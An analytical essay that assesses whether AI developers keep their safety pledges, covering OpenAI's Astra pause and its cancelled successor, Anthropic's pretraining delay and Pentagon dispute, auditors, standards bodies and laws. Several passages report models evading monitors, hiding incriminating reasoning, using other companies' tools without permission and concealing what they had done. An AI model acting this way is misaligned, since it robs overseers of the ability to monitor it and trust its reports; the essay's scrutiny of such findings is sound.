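| Had it published its reading before the launch? | No | No, it did so on the day | No, and its stated reason for reusing evaluations had been that the new model was weaker |
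| Could a careful reader have found the wording unclear? | Hardly, apart from the general let-out for some releases | Yes, and one did | Perhaps, over what counts as "material" |
| Does the reading fit the purpose of the pledge? | Poorly, as people can use the model for general chat | Fairly well, if the model can't act alone | Poorly, as a stronger mode may be more dangerous |
| What evidence is missing? | Any sign that xAI considered the threshold | A sound test of long-range autonomy | The additional evaluations and their dates |

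By these standards, OpenAI's ambiguity looks like an honest mistake that proved convenient. The table in its framework was badly drafted, and the company probably meant what it now says it meant. But on launch day it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, without a reliable test for the ability its interpretation depends on.

It also helps to check whether a company ever resolves a doubt against its own interests. In the same document, OpenAI accepted the High rating for hacking without being certain that it was warranted. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in case they were necessary. When a developer resolves some doubts this way, there is more reason to believe it about the others. xAI didn't do this with Grok Code Fast 1, and Google's first answer about Deep Think was the one that required no new work.

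A developer that discovers an unintended ambiguity in its pledge late can follow the stricter reading for the current model, then change the wording before the next one. For OpenAI, this would have meant limiting its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex until it had better monitoring or a better test. That could have been a significant sacrifice, since a company that sells coding tools presumably wants its engineers to use the best one, and the sacrifice would have made the gesture convincing.

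A company that publishes its readings of a pledge early could still announce a long list of convenient ones, but people would at least know to rely on it for less. No company can foresee every question, but its staff will usually run into the important ones before the public does. Tax authorities publish dated rulings on how they interpret unclear rules, and developers could do the same. At some point before 5 February, OpenAI's staff must have asked whether the misalignment safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company could have published its answer then.

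## When a developer holds back, is it because others count on it?

On Jones's account, an agent moved only by fear or self-interest isn't trustworthy. So when a developer stops work on a valuable model, the cost doesn't by itself show that the company takes people's dependence on it seriously. Jones would want to know whether the developer would still have stopped if nobody could punish it and it stood to gain nothing, but the same people depended on it.

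Nobody can run that experiment on a real company, but we can look at times when holding back was expensive and ask how much the company would have held back anyway out of self-interest.

### What OpenAI's framework required

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

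In the April 2025 version of its framework, which defines Critical in the same words, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the original 2023 version, OpenAI similarly allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after it had applied its safeguards.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue. Whether this kept the pledge depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The announcement listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If that list was a specification, the halt could end almost as soon as it began. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model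 over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, and Axios (2026), in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, both took the steps to be the ones the framework called for.

OpenAI probably kept its pledge, though people who had read only the words "halt further development" may have expected more. A list of controls is arguably not a standard, since it doesn't state how good each control has to be. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and eleven days later OpenAI was still putting some of them in place. However, it had paused the work that lacked them, which roughly serves the purpose of a halt.

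OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI hadn't committed to updating the framework in time, but an earlier update could have settled what a halt involved before the company had a valuable model to halt.

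### What stopped, and for how long

In July, OpenAI had also had a serious security incident involving other models. Its response to that incident overlapped with its response to Astra, and the two responses are easy to confuse.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
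| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, along with many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical, and still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

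In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the July incident rather than to the finding about Astra, so it would be wrong to cite the pause as an effect of the Critical threshold. OpenAI held back the large run for future versions of Astra for longer, while it set higher standards for the training environment.

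OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. That is a short delay, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is whether developers take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Her view fits Jones's account, since people were counting on OpenAI to make the model safe, and waiting a set number of weeks would not do that.

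The evidence on whether 27 days was enough is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. People who had expected OpenAI to wait for reliable monitoring did not get that, but the company did disclose the problem.

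### Would a selfish company have paused?

A company that cared only about itself would have had several reasons to slow down. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the things a Critical model might hack. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected share sale, and another incident could have frightened investors. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he also said that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

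But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason to carry on. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report.

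Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. He also made it clear that OpenAI still wanted to sell Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), he wrote that it needed "a little longer to do this safely", adding, "But hopefully not too long." This isn't damning, because someone can treat your dependence on them as a compelling reason to hold back and still look forward to the day when they no longer have to.

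The timing is more awkward for OpenAI. The public depended on it to contain its models just as much in June as in August, yet it imposed the strictest controls only after the incident. It admits that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run in which models used tools. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, complaining that the AI companies had been telling everyone else about the need for safeguards for over a year and "didn't do it themselves".

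If people's dependence stayed the same and OpenAI's conduct changed when the threat did, OpenAI seems to have been responding to the threat. But OpenAI also learned something from the incident. A parent who installs a stair gate after the baby's first fall may do so because they now know the baby can reach the stairs, not because they worry about what the neighbours will say. OpenAI may likewise have discovered in July that its containment was worse than it had believed. In that case, its earlier failing was a lack of competence, and we should expect a company that cared to make the change OpenAI made in August.

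### The cancelled model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by fear of another incident, because the company could have contained the model and sold it with the safeguards it already used. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to work much better without human help, and that OpenAI might have announced it at its developer conference the next day.

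Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its assigned task and the other whether it was honest about what it had done. In internal tests, it used other companies' tools without asking permission and tried to conceal what it had and hadn't done.

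It isn't clear that any pledge required the cancellation. OpenAI had said that models with Astra's hacking abilities need a very high standard of alignment, and its framework mentions minimal signs of deception as one way to show that a model is safe. But it hadn't published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether releasing GPT-6.1 would have broken a pledge.

Again, a selfish company might have done the same. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants to know what the agent did there, so a model that hides this is a bad product. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on sale already, which made the loss easier to bear. But customers tend to notice deception late, so a company interested only in the next quarter's sales might have taken the risk. The cancellation seems slightly stronger than the August pause as evidence that OpenAI cares about more than its own safety.

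Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports Jain's view that OpenAI should develop models safely both inside the company and when it releases them. The principle is right, but dropping a launch doesn't by itself protect anyone from a model that staff can still use.

### How much a pause should change one's mind

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a developer treats public reliance on it as a compelling reason. If it does, there is a 90% chance it will pause when it finds a serious danger. (The chance isn't 100%, because even a compelling reason is sometimes outweighed.) Otherwise, the developer is merely self-interested. You then learn that it has paused.

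Imagine 1,000 such developers. Of the 300 that treat reliance as compelling, 270 pause. If self-interested developers pause 80% of the time, 560 of the other 700 also pause. Of the 830 developers that pause, then, 270 treat reliance as compelling, or about 33%. Seeing a developer pause has raised your estimate by only three percentage points, from 30%.

Now suppose that pausing hurts a developer's interests so much that self-interested developers would do it only 20% of the time. Then 140 of them pause. Developers that treat reliance as compelling account for the other 270 of the 410 pauses, so your estimate should rise to about 66%.

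| Chance that a self-interested developer would pause | Your estimate if it pauses | Your estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 20% | 66% | 5% |

If a developer carries on when even a selfish company would probably have paused, you have a fairly strong reason to think worse of it, although pausing would have earned it almost no credit (last column).

Even a long record of easy pauses is limited evidence. It would take thirteen pauses of the 80% kind to raise your estimate as much as one of the 20% kind, even if each pause were independent evidence. They may not be independent, because the same commercial interest might explain all thirteen.

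The example leaves out developers that are neither selfish nor moved by people's reliance. A company's leaders might pause because they are frightened of the technology themselves, and would do so even if nobody were counting on them. Another company's leaders might pause because they think it wrong to endanger people. The second company's motive is valuable, and Jones allows that concern for others can explain why someone treats dependence as a reason. But a company like this might protect people in the way it thought best and ignore what they were counting on it to do.

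Precise figures aren't justified for real cases. But after a serious security incident, with a share sale coming and staff leaving, most self-interested companies would probably have paused some of their work on Astra, so the August case belongs nearer the top row than the bottom one. GPT-6.1 might belong in the middle.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from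 November to January.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety projects. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

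No pledge still in force seems to have required the delay. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals can show that their models are safe, and Amodei claimed neither. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic didn't think it was far ahead. The delay looks much more like something the 2023 version would have required, but Anthropic had withdrawn that version's promise to pause nine months earlier.

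Anthropic deserves credit for the delay, which fits the company's claim that it might still pause without having promised to. But nobody could have planned around the delay, because Anthropic announced it only after it had begun.

The example's 90% is also too high for an act that nobody promised, since many trustworthy developers wouldn't think of it or wouldn't consider it necessary. Suppose 30% of developers that treat reliance as compelling would delay in this way, and 10% of self-interested ones would. Learning of the delay should then raise your estimate that the developer treats reliance as compelling from 30% to about 56%. The delay is good evidence because developers of the first kind are three times as likely to do it, even though most developers of either kind wouldn't.

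The 10% figure may not be fair, because a self-interested Anthropic would also have had reasons to delay. It would have wanted better security for its model weights. It was also campaigning for laws that would slow down its rivals, and its case would be more persuasive if it was already holding back. Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's share price proves very little, especially as the shares had fallen the week before, but the rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

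People also disagree about how much the delay achieved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls his essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

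The six-week delay could even matter less than the two-week wait, because the delay affects one training run, while the wait applies to each new frontier model. The 37-day figure depends on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development. Amodei and the forecasters could both be right about the six weeks, because a delay of that length might greatly reduce a company's sales and prestige but barely postpone the danger.

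What Anthropic gave up matters more than what the public gained for judging its motives, but less for deciding how safe to feel. A member of the public who hears "at least six weeks" and relaxes for that long is probably overestimating how safe they are.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic gave up more, and more visibly, in its dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year. The US Department of Defense wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that the first was incompatible with democratic values and that current models weren't reliable enough for the second. The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on what the military does.

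At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. It told a court that it could also lose billions of dollars in revenue, because other companies that worked with the military might have to stop using its models. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law.

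In the Pentagon case, the threat came from the customer. A company motivated only by fear of the government, or only by the contract, would have given in. Without the threat and the profit, refusing would have been easier. By contrast, a company that tests its models because it fears a regulator would have less reason to test them if that fear were removed.

Esteem is harder to rule out. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the refusal, and many of Anthropic's staff would have been dismayed if it had given way. But Anthropic couldn't have been confident that new customers would make up for the loss of the government and its contractors. Of these cases, this one is the most likely to belong in the bottom row of the table.

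It is less clear that Anthropic was responding to people's reliance. Many Americans would object to mass surveillance, but few can have been counting on an AI company to prevent it. Anthropic's stated reasons were about harm and democratic principle, and it might have refused even if nobody had known about its rules. Its conduct fits Hawley's account more easily, since it had published restrictions on how people could use its models and kept to them under pressure.

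The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept heavy losses to keep certain limits on how customers use its models, but it isn't evidence that the company will keep its other commitments. In the same week, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause training. Someone could rightly count on the company to keep its limits on customers and still be wrong to infer from its principled stand there that it would also keep its promise to pause.

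### A pledge that nobody could see

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It pledged to give this work, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team before it was a year old.

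When he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the pledged 20%. According to its unnamed sources, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the requests came to much less than the pledge allowed. In response to Leike's criticism, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

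OpenAI has a partial defence. It had four years to deliver and never published a schedule, so a slow first year wasn't automatically a breach. It also kept some safety researchers after breaking up the team, and it might have counted their work towards the total. But a company that means to spend the computing power later doesn't normally refuse modest requests early on and then disband the team that was supposed to use it. The pledge should also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company was acquiring much more.

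This case comes closer than the others to an experiment nobody can run, in which a developer's only reason to keep a commitment is that others count on it. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI divided its chips, so it had little to fear from neglecting the pledge, and it had already been praised for making it. Keeping the pledge meant giving the team chips that could have helped build or run products. The remaining reason to keep it was that people were counting on it, including researchers who had joined the team to do work that needed a lot of computing power. If the reporting is right, that reason wasn't enough to make OpenAI keep the pledge.

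In the earlier example, this would be a failure to act in the bottom row, which would lower an estimate of 30% to about 5%. The real drop should be smaller, because the reporting relies on unnamed sources and the estimate was about pausing rather than funding research. OpenAI has also changed a lot since 2024. In August 2026, it was willing to use a lot of computing power to monitor its models, though by then it had an incident of its own to worry about.

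### Does it matter why?

One might object that the motive doesn't matter. If Astra could have attacked a hospital's computers, then OpenAI made the patients safer by improving its safeguards before releasing the model, whether it did so out of concern for them or because of the share sale. Self-interest may even be the more dependable motive, since a conscientious manager can retire but the company will rarely lose interest in money.

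This is correct about the past, since we can judge whether August's pause was a good thing without knowing the motive. But people usually ask whether a developer is trustworthy because they are deciding what to count on next, and what a selfish company does next depends on its interests.

Astra was a threat to OpenAI as well as to everyone else, because a model that can break into well-defended computers can break into its maker's. But a model that could help someone create a dangerous virus might threaten millions of people without endangering OpenAI's servers. A health ministry that looked at the August pause and expected the same caution over biology would need to know how much of the caution behind the pause was self-protection.

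Or suppose a rival releases a model as capable as Astra with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework then allows it to relax its own requirements if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, already makes this kind of argument. He told Muncaster that freely available models had similar abilities to Astra's, so limiting access for legitimate customers only made security harder. He may be right, and a developer that took people's reliance seriously might sometimes agree with him. But a selfish developer would agree with him whenever customers started to leave, and would probably believe the evidence supported its decision.

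The share sale could have a similar effect. Before the sale, a safety scandal might ruin it. Afterwards, the company's managers may worry more about missing a sales target, even though the public would be counting on the company exactly as before. A delay that protected the share price in August could damage it a year later.

The objection is strongest when someone can keep the developer's interests in line with its pledge, for example through a fine larger than the profit from breaking it. People could then rely on the company without caring about its motives, as Baier's shoppers rely on the shopkeeper. The objection is weakest for pledges like the one of 20% of computing power, where breaking the promise was profitable and hard to detect, and the people counting on it could do little except resign.

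## How could outsiders tell which developers are trustworthy?

Jones writes in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that "unsignalled or unreliably signalled trustworthiness is no use to us". The researchers who joined OpenAI's superalignment team could hardly have known whether they would get the computing power they were counting on. People outside a company know even less, and a developer that deserves trust may look to them much like one that doesn't.

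Saying "trust me" doesn't help much because, as Baier pointed out, nobody can accept that invitation at will. You either trust the speaker already or want to know why you should. Jones therefore wants people to signal their trustworthiness by doing something that anticipates how others would like to count on them. A developer that wanted hospitals to rely on it for warnings about security flaws could begin by warning them about a small flaw that nobody had asked about. It would also have to understand what hospitals would notice, since a hospital manager may learn nothing from a 200-page safety report that a specialist would find very informative.

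Alfano and Huijts describe two ways to signal trustworthiness. One is to be open about your reasoning as well as your conclusions, so that others can see which considerations move you. The other is to have someone people already trust vouch for you. AI developers do some of both, and outsiders can learn different things from each.

| Signal | What it shows about competence | What it shows about motive | Which domain it covers |
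|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test results | Skill at testing, if it describes its methods | Little, unless the results are embarrassing | The dangers it tested for |
| Outside testing | The same, with less risk of flattery | Whether it grants access it could refuse | Whatever it lets the testers examine |
| An audit | Whether its procedures work | How it responds to bad findings | Whatever the auditor's standard covers |
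| A resignation in protest | Depends on what the person saw | Sometimes a lot | Mainly the person's own work |
| Joining a standards body | Little, until there are standards | Little, if joining is cheap | Whatever the members agree on |

### Testers and their friends

If a developer explains how it tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, a biologist can judge whether the tests were good. But good tests don't show whether the company would have delayed the release if the results had been worse. Its published reasoning about a borderline result is more informative, because it shows what the company weighed against the danger. However, the company chooses which reasons to publish, and it is unlikely to disclose that it cut testing short because a rival was about to launch.

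Suppose a hospital trusts a developer because an outside tester does. On Alfano and Huijts's account, the hospital has to trust the tester in the relevant domain, the tester has to trust the developer in the same domain, and the hospital has to trust the tester's judgement of who is trustworthy. They argue that this gives the hospital a reason to trust the developer, though not a conclusive one. People who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at judging competence in others, and a tester who cared that the hospital was depending on it wouldn't knowingly recommend a developer that would let the hospital down.

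The argument about competence applies well to AI, but the argument about caring is weaker if the tester has reasons to please the developer. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free access to the models they study. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics say its financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors.

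Some of these ties are hard for a competent tester to avoid, since few people know how to test a frontier model without having worked with a company that builds one. METR also published its judgement that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a danger threshold, which is some evidence that the ties haven't stopped it from speaking out. But a rival that METR criticised would still have grounds to complain about them, and METR can't vouch for developers very effectively if half the industry rejects its findings.

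*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that leading companies test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, but they might exaggerate the dangers or go easy on each other in the hope of getting the same treatment. Dario Amodei prefers to place outside evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access", which should make it much harder for a company to supply the wrong model or hide an unfavorable result.

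Rubio-Licht also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside testers can't by themselves change what companies do. She wants agreed ways of measuring, channels for reporting failures to the people they affect, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without these, she says, an evaluation may end up "as a checkbox exercise".

### Auditors by 31 December

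Jones thinks certification boards and watchdogs can help secure competence and help people see their own competence accurately. When these bodies work properly, they also signal the competence of those they certify.

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other commitments. By the end of December, each company is also to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

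All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. IT之家 adds that the "key areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor had still not been fully defined. A company that hires an auditor on 30 December will have kept its pledge, but outsiders will have learned only that it hired one on time. They will learn more if an auditor reports a problem and the company acts on it.

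Outsiders also need to know what the auditor checked. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to make it public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies could train their models to pass a test they had read. But if even the outline is secret, a pass can reassure only the officials who know what the test required.

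### When staff leave

Employees can see things that auditors can't, and those who resign in protest give up a good salary to speak out. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken".

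Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but weak evidence about any particular pledge. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, he wanted a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. He could have wanted a pause even if Anthropic had kept every promise.

Robinson's departure bears more directly on trust, because outsiders depend on the reports he oversaw. If by "broken" he meant that managers had removed bad results from the reports, people should trust them much less. If he meant the staff were overworked and quarrelsome, the reports might still be accurate. A departing employee who wants to help outsiders could say which report was misleading and what it left out, as far as the law and their contract allow.

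The companies' replies were no more specific. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings about AI, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI mentioned its recent pause in training. These claims are true, but they don't address whether either company had behaved irresponsibly in the ways its former employee meant. The reporter found that the companies had treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders, just when they needed new funding.

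A lack of resignations also proves little. Staff may stay because they are satisfied, because they own shares, or because they think they can do more good from inside. Several departures from one team over the same specific complaint are much better evidence about a developer than one departure over the direction of the industry.

Employees who stay and report a problem may be more useful still. The law firm Steptoe explains that California's law lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Contractors were the people chatting with Anthropic's models during the eleven months when its bioweapon filters were off.

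### A standards body run by the companies

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a body that would provide one, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

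The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. A Chinese news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That could be its most useful job. If such a body had existed in February, OpenAI could have asked it how to interpret its own table of safeguards instead of deciding for itself on launch day.

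However, the AI companies' body would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are so far unspecified. FINRA, the model for the plan, answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can fine brokers and expel them from the industry. If the companies that need auditing choose who certifies the auditors, they have an obvious interest in getting lenient ones certified.

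The companies initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Asking for an overseer is some evidence of good faith, but it is weaker evidence if the overseer would also hold back competitors. Olson reports that the White House adviser David Sacks suspects the leading labs of wanting to preserve their lead. According to 李, critics also fear that the body could shut out developers of open models. One person who had worked with an earlier industry forum doubted that such organisations solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public concern.

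### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have gone further than voluntary standards, but all three let developers decide much of what goes into a safety framework.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies that sign it; the EU's AI Act binds the others too |
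| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it, review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days | Publish a framework and follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Write a framework with tiers of risk, follow it, and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more |
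| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | The AI Act allows fines from August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a large developer also may not misstate whether it is following its framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The California Legislature's analysis lists concessions made since an earlier draft, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempting false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Another concession lets developers keep their assessments of the risks from using their models internally out of public view and send the state a confidential summary. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about internal use, so outsiders will often lack the evidence to settle similar disputes.

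California's million-dollar fine is not much of a threat. In spring 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, or about a million dollars every half hour. The European maximum for a company of that size would be around $600 million. A public finding that a developer had broken the law might hurt it more than the Californian fine, but somebody would first have to bring a case and win it.

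Nor does SB 53 stop a developer from weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the change with a reason.

As of 4 December, three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. None has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect.

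### Anthropic's two documents

The framework that binds a developer under SB 53 can be different from the one it is known for. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

Anthropic said at the time that the older policy would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from or exceeds what regulators require. A good argument for this is that a company that revises its policy several times a year will want to experiment with it, and if every ambitious sentence could lead to a fine, its lawyers would soon remove them. Keeping a separate legal document may allow the voluntary one to be more ambitious.

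Gallagher objects that the legal document is much less detailed. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so only Anthropic's vague commitments are enforceable, not its detailed ones. She expects other developers to do the same if even the most safety-conscious company treats the law as a reason to commit to as little as possible. The lack of detail is also awkward because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 as a way to make companies explain how they manage risk.

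The choice of document probably made no difference to the promise to pause. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal document, Anthropic could still have dropped the promise in February 2026 by publishing the new version with its reasons, as it did. The choice matters more for promises that remain in the policy. If Anthropic failed to publish a Risk Report on time, it would break a commitment in Hawley's sense, but California could fine it only if the legal document contained the same duty or Anthropic had misled people about what it was doing. People who hear that the law requires Anthropic to follow its safety framework may easily think this means the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the legal document.

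### Who should write the standards?

Gallagher argues that auditing won't help if the standards demand little. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to comply with. She contrasts this with financial auditing, where a company would not be allowed to write the rules for its own audit. In the United States, a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules under the SEC's supervision.

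This is a good argument for having someone other than the companies write the safety assessments, but AI is harder to audit than money. An auditor who doubts that a company has $10 million in the bank can ask the bank. Nobody can look up what a model is able to do, and a test that finds no dangerous ability may have failed to bring it out. Financial auditors also check accounts for a past year, whereas safety auditors have to predict how a model will behave when millions of people use it. Mistakes in a safety audit could also contribute to an epidemic, whose victims nobody could compensate, whereas investors misled by a financial audit can sometimes recover their money.

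The six companies that promised the White House an auditor will hire their own, just as companies choose and pay their financial auditors. That should worry people, because Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, opposes having lawmakers prescribe the rules. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the lack of detailed requirements in SB 53 is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Ball thinks technologists should take the lead.

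The companies' experience supports him. In 2023 Anthropic promised a safety margin that turned out to be impossible to measure, and xAI set a precise limit on a test that arguably measured the wrong thing. The companies were at least able to drop these rules within a year or two. If the rules had been law, developers might still be obeying them.

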